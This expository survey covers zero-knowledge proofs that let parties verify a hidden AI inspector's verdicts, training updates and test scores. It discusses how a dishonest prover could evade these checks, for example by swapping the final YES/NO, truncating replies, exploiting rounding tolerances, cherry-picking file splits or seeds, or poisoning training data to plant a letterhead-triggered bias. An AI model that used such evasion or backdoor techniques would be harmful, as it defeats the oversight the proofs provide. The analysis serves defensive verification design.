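The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each row of the table, multiplied by the number of times the inspectorate says it used that row. If the inspectorate had pretended that the output for distance 1 was 5, the left side would contain $1/(\alpha-105)$, which no row of the table could balance. The two sides would then differ for nearly every $\alpha$. The sum-check protocol is used to verify the two long sums.

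This argument has a gap that only appears at large scale. Because the numbers wrap around at a prime, if a false fraction occurs exactly as many times as the prime, its copies add up to zero. With a 255-bit prime this could never happen. But for Qwen2.5-32B with a 16,384-token input, Sable has to prove about 700 billion lookups with a prime of 2.1 billion. Solberg closes the gap by dividing the lookups into batches of about a billion and keeping a separate count for each.

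The three outputs are 10, 4 and 4, which add up to 18. Softmax still has to divide each output by 18, and the inspectorate proves the division by using multiplication. To show that 10 out of 18 is 55%, it supplies the quotient 55 and the remainder 10, and proves that $100\cdot10=18\cdot55+10$. It must also use another lookup to prove that the remainder is less than 18, since otherwise it could claim 54% with a remainder of 28.

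A table that covered every 64-bit input would have about 18 billion billion rows, too many to write down. Jolt Atlas, which Benno and colleagues adapted from a prover for ordinary programs, splits such a table algebraically into small pieces so that the prover never has to hold all of it.

### Linking the layers

Each sum-check leaves a claim about the activations that went into it, such as the 17 above. Those activations were the output of the previous layer, so the inspectorate proves the claim with a sum-check on that layer, which leaves a new claim about the layer before it. The proof works backwards from the verdict through the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, until the only claims left are one about the file itself and one or more about each layer's weights. The inspectorate settles the claims about weights by opening mixtures of the committed weights.

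An inspected party checking its own verdict can confirm the last claim from its own copy of the file. To let rivals check it too, the inspectorate can commit to the file as it did to the weights, and open one mixture of the file's contents in zero knowledge. The agreed prompt stays public, so everyone can check that the inspector received the same instructions each time.

Working backwards also limits how much memory Sable needs. For a 16,384-token file, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion numbers, more than fit in the memory of the machine Solberg used. Sable goes through the model twice and recalculates numbers when it needs them, so it never has to keep more than one layer in memory. Other systems divide the proof itself. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) makes proofs layer by layer, and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren et al., 2026) builds them from reusable proofs of individual operations, which can be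 combined for any architecture.

Language models add a difficulty because they write one token at a time, and each token depends on all the previous ones. Reproducing that loop inside a proof would take a great deal of computation. Gailly and colleagues avoid this by proving that the finished text is correct. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, can read a completed text in one pass and produce its choice for the next token at every position, so it is enough to prove one pass and show that each choice matches the token that actually came next. The proof needs only the last choice if the inspector answers YES or NO straight away, but it needs all of them if the inspector reasons for several pages first.

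The first step of the computation also needs proof. The model turns each token into a list of numbers by reading a row of a large table, and a prover that could choose the wrong row could run the inspector on a different file. Benno and colleagues say that DeepProve's public code lacked lookup arguments for these table reads when they looked at it. The *DeepProve* repository lists this step among those it proves, and also lists Llama 2 among the models that work end to end.

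### Keeping the weights secret during the proof

The example above was not zero-knowledge. By sending $a(5)=12$, the inspectorate disclosed one equation about its four hidden weights, and three more like it would let anyone solve for all of them. A large model's weights leak in the same way, but more slowly. Sable is not zero-knowledge either, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. An inspectorate that published one proof per file could expose its weights in a single large inspection. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable only for open models.

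Benno and colleagues fix this with a technique called BlindFold. The prover sends all its sum-check messages inside Pedersen commitments. To prove that the committed numbers would pass the verifier's checks, it blends them with random numbers that pass the same kind of checks and discloses only the blend. This adds little overhead because checking a proof involves so little arithmetic.

FlashProve is the largest system with zero knowledge built in. The AI company Anthropic developed it with academic collaborators, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for customers to check which model answered them. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg, each commitment to them can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, so few inspectorates would ever reach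 the limit. One that did would have to publish a new commitment and prove that it contains the same weights as the old one. The two commitments look unrelated, so without this proof the inspectorate could swap the inspector during the changeover.

### What a proof costs

In 2024, ZKML needed about an hour to prove one run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. The same year, zkLLM took under 15 minutes per run for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, zkGPT cut the proving time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Gailly and colleagues point out that neither zkLLM nor zkGPT covered a complete reply. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as work on particular components such as softmax.

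DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which Gailly and colleagues say is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. When they spread the proving over several machines, they reached 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

Three systems from the second half of 2026 work with models that could plausibly serve as inspectors. FlashProve can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that Maverick is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, and that the work needed for the proof depends mainly on those. Sable proves the outputs of dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and of a smaller mixture of experts. The third system comes from the company Attestable, which announced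 results for Google's Gemma 4 31B in August.

| System | Model | Conditions | Tokens proved per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Work not spread over several machines | 2.9 | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Work not spread over several machines | 1.4 | Gailly and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, one text of 4,096 tokens, weights not protected | 44 | Solberg |
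| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 graphics processor, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at once, weights hidden | 111 | Razzaq |

Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on one H100, for a single text of 16,000 tokens. The figure is believable, since Sable achieves a similar speed on a model of about the same size. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the launch, notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks "alpha". As of 12 August, the company had released nothing that would let others repeat them, and it had not said which proof system it uses. Without knowing the proof system, reviewers can't tell whether a cheating prover would be caught, and an inspected party could not rely on the results.

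The speeds in the table are hard to compare because the proofs cover different things. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the one the model chose to follow a given text. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. If an inspector wrote "No violation in the first folder, but the second contains...", someone could cut the reply after "folder" and make it appear to clear the party. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the rule for stopping, and any random choices, which it derives from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve's narrower proof is enough for an inspector that only outputs YES or NO.

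Length is a bigger problem for FlashProve, since 1,024 tokens is only about two pages of text. Many violations would show up only when someone compares documents, such as a purchase order for chips and an inventory that omits them. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but at that length about half of its work goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. The work for attention quadruples whenever the text doubles in length.

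Producing a proof still takes far more computing than producing the verdict. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as much. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a ratio of about 72 for FlashProve, or about 94 when the ordinary system runs at its heaviest tested load. These figures use different baselines. Solberg compares proving with running the same integer model, while Anthropic compares it with running an 8-bit floating-point version on eight H100s with widely used serving software. Still, progress has been fast. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only previous proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single text of that length, or under four minutes for a batch of 24.

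These ratios would be a problem for a company with millions of customers, but they would probably be acceptable for an inspectorate. If it had to examine a million tokens of a party's documents, roughly ten novels, one H100 could prove all of the verdicts in about two and a half hours at FlashProve's speed. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so a million tokens would cost about 16 dollars, not including the cost of adding zero knowledge. Proofs for a hundred times as much material would still cost less than sending a human inspector for a week.

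The inspected party's share of the work is smaller but noticeable. A FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. For the million tokens above, cut into pieces of 1,024, the party would download about 18 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly six hours checking them on one thread. Sable's proofs are larger, at 106 to 477 mebibytes each, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check. Solberg's planned remedy is a second, much shorter proof that the first one passes its checks. The second proof could also supply the missing zero knowledge, but so far only parts of it exist.

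### What the parties can still see

In most of these systems, the weights are secret but the architecture is public. The verifier must know the number of layers and the size of each matrix, because these determine the number of sum-check rounds and how the claims link together.

Revealing the network's dimensions can matter if the inspectorate started from a public model. A network with exactly the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B is probably a retrained Qwen2.5-32B. An evader could download the original, practise on it, and try the same tricks on the hidden version, since tricks that work on one model often work on related ones. But if the parties already knew the previous version of the inspector, they also know its architecture, so the dimensions of an update that changes only the weights reveal nothing new. In that case, the inspectorate would need to hide the architecture only if it wanted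 to switch to a different one in secret.

The simplest way to hide a network's depth would be to pad it with layers that do nothing. If the parties agreed on a maximum of 100 layers, the proof for a 64-layer model would take over 50% more work. Song's design aims to hide more than depth, including the width of the layers, whether the model is a mixture of experts, and the number format. It puts the architecture's description inside the commitment and opens it only within the proof. This adds about 400,000 entries to the record of the computation, compared with 1.47 billion in the full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But the present version still fixes the rough dimensions of dense models publicly and does not yet hide the type of architecture.

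Song can keep that overhead low because the system commits to a record of everything the model did and then checks only a random sample of the steps, instead of proving the whole computation. With the default settings, a provider could get up to half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which would make nearly every step wrong. A dishonest inspectorate could instead run the real inspector in full, let it write 500 tokens of reasoning, and change only the final YES to NO. Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the guarantee. Stricter sampling would help, but lowering the tolerated share from a half to a tenth already multiplies the proof's overhead by about 6.6, and one token in 500 is far below a tenth. An inspectorate would therefore need a full proof of at least the step that decides the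 verdict.

The weights can also leak through information outside the proofs. Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure to produce it not depend on the secrets. Suppose the integer arithmetic fails on certain unusual files and the inspectorate has to report that no proof is available. A party that submitted many slightly different files could learn something about the hidden weights from which ones failed. The inspectorate could at least send all its proofs on a fixed schedule and build the inspector so that every permitted file leads to a valid proof.

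### What the proof gives the inspected party

With these proofs, a company that receives a YES can confirm that the committed inspector gave that answer about the company's own file. It can also confirm that its competitors were judged with the same hidden model and the same prompt.

The inspectorate can still cheat in how it uses the model. If the inspector can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, the inspectorate has to cut a long file into pieces, and it could try a thousand different places to cut until one version produced a YES. Suppose an innocent file triggers a false alarm in one attempt out of a thousand. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a thousand would be about 63%, and the proof of that verdict would still be valid. To protect someone, the inspectorate could look for cuts that avoid a YES, or leave out the incriminating file. The specification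 therefore has to fix how the inspectorate divides files, and the parties have to require exactly one proof for every piece of every file submitted.

These proofs give the party no reason to think the inspector is good, since a biased model's verdicts have valid proofs too. If someone had trained the hidden model to answer NO whenever a document bears a certain ministry's letterhead, everyone would still face the same model, and it would treat that letterhead the same way no matter who submitted the document.

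The proof lets the parties apply to each verdict whatever they have learned about the committed model by other means. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, gives this as a main reason to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor can then tell whether the running model is the version that outsiders evaluated or a modified one, to which their results no longer apply. For an undisclosed update, no such results exist until the inspectorate proves something about the new weights.

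## Proving how the updated weights were trained

With a proof of training, the inspectorate can show how it produced the new weights. It commits to its training files and to the starting weights, usually those of the previous version, and proves that the agreed procedure, run on those files, turns the starting weights into the new ones. An inspectorate that had edited a few weights by hand or trained on undeclared files could not produce this proof.

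Proving how the updated weights were trained takes far more computation than proving a verdict, because training runs the model on thousands of files and changes the weights after every batch.

### From one step to a thousand

Models usually learn by gradient descent. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ times $x$. The weight is 3, and a training example has $x = 2$ and the correct answer 10. The model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. The squared error is $(2w-10)^2$, and its slope (the gradient) at $w = 3$ is $2\cdot(-4)\cdot 2 = -16$, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With a learning rate of $1/16$, the step raises the weight by 1, to 4.

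To prove this step, the inspectorate shows that the example $(2, 10)$ belongs to the committed dataset, that the prediction $6$, the error $-4$ and the gradient $-16$ are correct, and that the new commitment contains the updated weight, $4$. In a neural network, a forward pass calculates the predictions and a backward pass calculates the gradients. For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass normally has two, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's input. The sum-check protocol therefore still works, but it has to cover about three times as much arithmetic as for the forward pass alone.

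*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each step this way and combines the proofs. After each step, the prover commits to the new weights and makes a proof of that step's arithmetic. From step 2 onward, the proof also shows that the prover has checked a valid proof for the previous step. This is practical because checking a proof is a short computation, so proving that one has checked it adds fairly little work. The inspected party needs only the last proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps.

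The inspectorate's share of the work is much larger. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per training step. They report in the February 2024 version of their paper that each step takes 22 minutes to prove, 43 times faster than with general-purpose methods for folding proofs. An update of 1,000 steps, covering only 16,000 images, would take 15.3 days to prove if the prover handled the steps one after another. An inspector with 32 billion parameters would be 3,200 times as large as this network.

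### Fine-tuning the previous version

An inspectorate would normally fine-tune the previous inspector, which means training it a little further on new files, rather than train a new one from scratch. A common shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the old weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. For example, a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces it with $W + BA$. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so training changes only 65,536 numbers.

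*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system that proves LoRA fine-tuning. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the thin matrices, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step on OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, takes about 250 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). At that speed, proving 1,000 steps in sequence would take 2.9 days. The proof takes more computation than the small number of trained weights might suggest, because the frozen weights are still used in the forward pass and in passing gradients back to earlier layers.

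VeriLoRA proves a single training step, so the inspectorate would have to show that each step begins with the weights the previous one produced. The simplest way is to publish a commitment to the thin matrices after every step and use it in the proofs of that step and the next. The parties would then learn how many steps the update took, but nothing about the weights.

Three days of computing is acceptable for an inspectorate that updates its model every few months. The parties also benefit if they know the starting weights and have already tested them. But LoRA does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change. A few tens of thousands of new numbers per matrix could easily be enough to teach the model to answer NO whenever a certain letterhead appears.

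Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, add rules about the training data. Their scheme commits to each training file together with tags for its source, its licence, the program that prepared it and the policy categories it belongs to. The published policy sets a ceiling for each category in each epoch (a pass through the training data). If $e_t$ marks the files used in step $t$, $M$ records which category each file belongs to, and $\gamma$ lists the ceilings, the proof has to show that

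$$\sum_t M e_t \le \gamma .$$

Suppose the parties agree that at most 500 training files may come from any one country. The inspectorate uses 480 from one country and 310 from another. It can prove that both totals are within the limit without revealing which files it used or what the totals were. In the tests, hiding the choice of files added 6.4% to the proving time. The scheme does not check the tags, so the proof is still valid if an official tags a file with the wrong country.

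Akgül and colleagues report that proving one training step takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. We should be cautious about these numbers because the paper does not name the model or give its size. If each proof covers a full batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens, as the set-up implies, the system proves about 7,800 tokens per second at rank 8 on a server with up to four graphics processors. FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor, and it does not prove a backward pass. A very small model might explain the difference. Another reason for caution is that the paper's bibliography gets two first names wrong in its entry for Kaizen.

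| System | Model | Proving time per step | 1,000 steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, all of them trained | 22 minutes | 15.3 days |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, 13 billion parameters, LoRA | about 250 seconds | 2.9 days |
| Akgül and colleagues, rank 8 | Not named, LoRA | 16.8 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| Akgül and colleagues, rank 16 | Not named, LoRA | 31.2 seconds | 8.7 hours |

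The inspectorate could shorten the wait by proving many training steps at once, since it knows all the intermediate weights when training ends. The total amount of computing would stay the same.

### Whole numbers and the hardware's own arithmetic

All the systems in the table replace the model's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, as proofs of inference do. This causes an extra difficulty for training, because floating-point hardware rounds after every operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

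Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of threads and often combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive, so two runs of the same training program on the same data can end with different weights. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out that floating-point training leaves no unique record for a verifier to check against. They built a proof of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, using a whole-number version whose accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's.

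An inspectorate can deal with this as it can with inference, by making the whole-number version official. The weights from whole-number training become the new inspector, and the proof applies to exactly those weights. The inspectorate has to run this computation anyway to prove it. The model loses some quality. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%.

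The gap matters more to someone who wants to know what a data centre has been doing. If a treaty limits training runs, a proof about a whole-number calculation shows nothing about the floating-point calculation that the chips performed. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that proofs can follow the floating-point standard directly, but it covers verdicts, not training, and tests its system on standard datasets such as images of handwritten digits.

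### Spot checks on a large training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check the hardware's own arithmetic in the largest training runs. An inspectorate might need something like this if the parties don't trust the model the inspector started from, or if the inspectorate decides to train a new one from scratch. The inspectorate would then be the trainer, and an auditor would act for the inspected parties.

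Before the run, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to a precise description of one training step, the dataset and the initial weights. It hashes the dataset using a Merkle tree: it hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To show later that a file belongs to a dataset of a million files, the trainer needs only the 20 hashes that link the file to that last hash. The auditor then picks some files at random, and the trainer proves one complete training step on them. This shows that the committed description matches a computation the trainer can carry out.

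At every step of the run, the trainer's chips hash six blocks of intermediate numbers in each layer. The trainer publishes these hashes in a chain, each depending on the one before, so it can't go back and change a step. The trainer could still invent a consistent set of numbers for a run that never took place. To prevent this, the auditor attaches a device to the cables between the machines that hashes the data passing through. In a weaker version, network cards with signed software do the hashing, which avoids installing new devices but requires trusting the cards' manufacturer.

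The auditor signs a section of the chain so that it can't be changed, and only then picks random steps from it and random values computed in those steps. For each step, the trainer loads the weights it stored and reruns the computation. The trainer then proves in zero knowledge that the chosen values match the published hashes and follow from the values before them. Any chosen values that were sent between machines must also match the auditor's record of the traffic.

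To match the chip's rounding exactly, the proof splits every floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses whole-number equations to check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded as the standard prescribes. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it take about 90 of these equations, called constraints. The chips must also add in the same order in the rerun as in the original run, so the trainer has to give up some of the shortcuts that make graphics processors fast.

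Checking each operation takes so much computation that the auditor checks only a random sample. If at least 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss them all is at most about $0.99^{4605}$, or $10^{-20}$. But if only 100 of the 33.6 million entries in a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix are wrong, the same number of checks has only about a 1.4% chance of finding any of them.

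Sampling suits a treaty that limits computing power, because breaking such a treaty takes a lot of undeclared work. A state that trains on twice the declared data has to use undeclared files in half its training steps, and seven random checks have an over 99% chance of catching it. A dishonest inspectorate can achieve its aim with much less undeclared work. If it uses undeclared files in 10 out of 1,000 steps, seven checks have about a 7% chance of catching it.

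It could even replace all the weights in a single step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mixture of 10,610 challenges, most of them small, for a run of 100,000 steps. If the auditor spreads them evenly at random, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them lands on the doctored step, and most of the challenges would check just one operation in that step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues appeal to the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a proof by reading a few random places in it. But that theorem requires the prover to rewrite the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error over many places, and an ordinary training record doesn't have this redundancy.

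For a short update, the inspectorate can prove every training step so that none is missed. It would have to keep the weights from each step, which comes to 64 terabytes for 1,000 steps of a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each. It would no longer need the device on the cables to show that the weights came from the data, because every step would have its own proof. The proposed proof would still check only a sample of the numbers within each step.

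### Estimates of 2–10% and 500,000-fold

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build. They expect their scheme to add $2 million to $10 million, or 2–10%, to the cost of a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which they put at $100 million.

These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The largest part is the overhead of making the chips add in a fixed order, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured, but only for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. It rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with 8,192, so an inspector that learns from long files would probably have a higher overhead. They estimate that hashing adds 0.5–1.5%, assuming a more efficient program than the one they describe, and that the sample of proofs adds about 0.33%.

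They also list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved a backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million parameters. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another is that chips sometimes make undetected errors. A run of this size would have about 100 to 1,000 of them, so an honest trainer could fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame the hardware for a failure.

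The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, because the data determine which parts of such a model run. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Both exclusions matter for inspectors, because the inspector could well be a mixture of experts like Llama 4 Maverick, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason before they answer. The design also excludes training spread over several data centres and traffic inside a single machine.

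A year earlier, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic about zero-knowledge proofs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000-fold and expected such proofs to reveal the model's architecture. They instead recommend six layers of verification, which consist of security features in chips, monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers.

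Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept 500,000-fold as a fair estimate of the overhead of the existing approach, which proves the whole computation. The 2–10% overhead of their own method comes from adding hashing and a fixed order of addition to ordinary training, and from proving only a tiny sample of the computation.

In their other estimates, training costs $100 million for 100,000 steps, or about $1,000 per step. A sampled proof covering every layer of a step would take seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost about $14,000. Proving every step this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. If the proof checked every multiplication in a step instead of a sample, it would need about $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ constraints and, at the same speed and price, cost around $3 billion. That is three million times the cost of the step, which is even higher than Baker and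 colleagues' figure.

The proposal replaces complete proofs of training with an audit, rather than making complete proofs 100,000 times cheaper. Whether an audit is enough depends on how small a deviation the parties are worried about. For a 1,000-step update of a 405-billion-parameter model, sampled proofs of all the steps would cost about $14 million. Proofs for an inspector of more ordinary size would cost less, but an inspectorate that trains using whole-number arithmetic could use the much cheaper sum-check protocol and prove the training without sampling.

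### Proofs that tolerate rounding

The sum-check protocol takes little computation because it tests a whole matrix product at one random point. With floating-point numbers, this test would reject honest provers. The prover and verifier add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ and their results don't match exactly, even if the product is right.

If the inspected party deals with this by accepting small mismatches, the inspectorate can exploit the tolerance to cheat. In the sum-check example with the wrong matrix entry, the inspectorate sent a false curve that differed from the true one by $6y$. With remainders modulo a huge prime, $6y$ is almost never zero at a random $y$. But if $y$ is an ordinary number between 0 and 1 and the inspected party tolerates differences below 0.1, the inspectorate succeeds whenever $y$ is less than $1/60$. Over many rounds, it can also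 shrink its error a little each time until the remaining error is within the tolerance.

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues found a way to control this for the sum-check protocol itself in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (EUROCRYPT 2026). In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues extended the idea to complete circuits, which are computations with many layers of additions and multiplications, in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. Both the prover and the verifier may round. The verifier always accepts an honest prover's answer within a distance $\Delta_0$ of the exact result and almost always rejects an answer further away than a larger distance $\Delta$. There is no guarantee for answers between these two distances.

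Das and colleagues take all random test points from the complex numbers of absolute value 1, where they can bound how often a false curve comes close to the true one. They set the tolerances backwards, starting from the input, so that a large error in the output can't become too small to detect along the way. They also give a zero-knowledge version.

These are theoretical results, without benchmarks, and the precision they require is a serious obstacle. For a circuit with $L$ layers and $S$ gates and a chance $\varepsilon$ of accepting a false answer, the main term in the number of binary digits between $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta$ grows like

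$$L \log S \cdot \log\!\left(\frac{L \log S}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With 100 layers, a trillion gates and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 74,000 digits, ignoring constant factors. Training hardware mostly uses 16 or 32. The formula gives a sufficient precision, but much less may be enough. If so, the method could replace the sampling of individual entries in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal. They think this change would let their proofs use 10 to 100 times less computation.

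Tolerances also have to limit the total error over all of training. If each weight may be off by 0.0001 at every step, an inspectorate can push a weight in the same direction 1,000 times and move it by 0.1. Akgül and colleagues' scheme also accepts each new weight within a tolerance. Enforcing that limit at every step doesn't stop the errors from adding up, although they argue that it prevents anyone from exploiting the tolerance. Exact whole-number training avoids this problem because it needs no tolerance.

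### What the training data can hide

Even a perfect proof of training leaves the inspectorate some choices, such as the random seed. The seed determines the order of the files, and different orders lead to slightly different models. An inspectorate could train a hundred versions, keep the one most lenient towards a friendly state, and give a valid proof for it. The parties can prevent this by contributing to the seed after the inspectorate has committed to the data, much as Kroll and colleagues proposed for the visa lottery. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists randomness as one reason it is still an open question which statements about modern training are worth proving and feasible to prove.

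The data are a more serious problem. The inspectorate could include 200 files that carry a certain ministry's letterhead and describe violations, and label them all NO. If it then follows the agreed procedure exactly, every step has a valid proof, but the new inspector may have learned to ignore that ministry's violations.

The data therefore need separate proofs. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining proofs of training with proofs that the data came from approved sources or excluded protected material. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can later choose a calculation to run on the data or weights and receive the result with a proof. For instance, the parties could ask how many training files are labeled YES although they contain only lawful chip research.

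Someone has to define "lawful chip research" precisely enough for a computer to count the files that qualify. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would apply a public classifier, a second model that sorts the training files, to a random sample. They use Hoeffding's bound, which requires about 26,500 files to estimate the qualifying share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. That margin is too wide to reveal 200 bad files among 200,000, which make up only 0.1%. The inspectorate could instead run the classifier on all 200,000. At 1,000 tokens per file and FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take about three weeks on one H100.

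But if the classifier is public from the start, the inspectorate can adjust its bad files until they pass, just as an evader would with a published inspector. The parties should therefore choose the classifier only after the inspectorate has committed to the data.

An inspected party might also want to know whether the inspectorate trained the new model on the party's confidential files, which the model could leak. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, studies a similar case, in which a bank suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records, the company commits to its training data, and an auditor learns which training examples are in the bank's set without seeing any of them. Each example takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, so 200,000 files would take about 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes.

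Sharma's protocol works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. It also uses one commitment to the data for the proof of training and another for the comparison with the bank's records, and it does not yet prove that both contain the same data. A cheat could therefore train on one dataset and submit another for comparison. The comparison also detects only exact matches, so changing a single digit in a stolen record would hide it.

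Honest data can also produce a biased inspector. If nearly all the confirmed violations in the inspectorate's archive came from one country, a model trained on it may flag that country's paperwork too readily. The files would be genuine, the labels correct and every training step proved, so the parties would find the bias only by testing the finished model.

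## Proving test results for a hidden model

To find out whether a new inspector flags innocent parties, someone can run it on files that everyone agrees are compliant and count the false alarms. Since the weights are hidden, the inspectorate has to run this test itself and prove the result. The proof covers only the finished model, so the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took.

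*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that does this for large language models. It proves the score that a committed model gets on a set of texts. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the protocol proves nothing about the training steps.

### Fixing the model before the test

In the protocol, a trainer proves things to an auditor. Here the inspectorate is the trainer, and the auditor acts for the inspected parties. They proceed in this order:

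1. The auditor fixes a measure, which turns the model's outputs on a set of texts into one number, and an acceptance band in which that number must lie. The measure could be the number of false alarms, and the band could run from 0 to 3.
2. The inspectorate writes out the architecture and the measure as a fixed list of calculations, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the challenge set and sends it to the inspectorate.
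4. The inspectorate runs the model on the challenge set, commits to the score, and proves that the score follows from the committed weights. It uses sum-checks and lookups, as in a proof of a verdict.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the band.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters most. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the test cases in advance can pass an audit with a model that does badly on other cases of the same kind. Every proof in such an audit can be valid, because the model does get that score on those cases.

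Once the inspectorate has committed to the weights, the share $p$ of all compliant files on which the model would raise a false alarm is fixed. Nobody knows $p$, but each compliant file that the auditor then draws at random has probability $p$ of causing a false alarm. The auditor can therefore use the results on the sample to draw conclusions about the files outside it.

Luck and colleagues prove that this order, which they call "commit-sample-prove", works with any commitment scheme and any zero-knowledge proof system that have the standard security properties. The difficult part of their proof is ruling out a cheat who keeps several models ready and picks one after seeing the cases. They imagine rewinding the cheat to the moment after the commitment and sending fresh cases. If the cheat passes repeatedly with one model, that model must be good. If the cheat passes with different models,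 the same commitment has been opened in two ways, which a binding commitment makes infeasible.

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier protocol in which the provider commits to its weights and the customer publishes a hash of the test set before revealing it, so the customer can't swap in harder cases later. Inspected parties should also have to publish a hash of their test sets before revealing them, because a party that wants to block an update would otherwise have a reason to pick the strangest lawful files it can find.

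Liang and colleagues estimate that their proof has about 127 bits of security, so faking the score is infeasible in practice. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the test cases are good.

### Which number to prove

The default measure in zkLLMPoT is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct next token. If an inspector assigns a probability of 90% to the correct answer, NO, on a compliant file, its loss on that file is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105.

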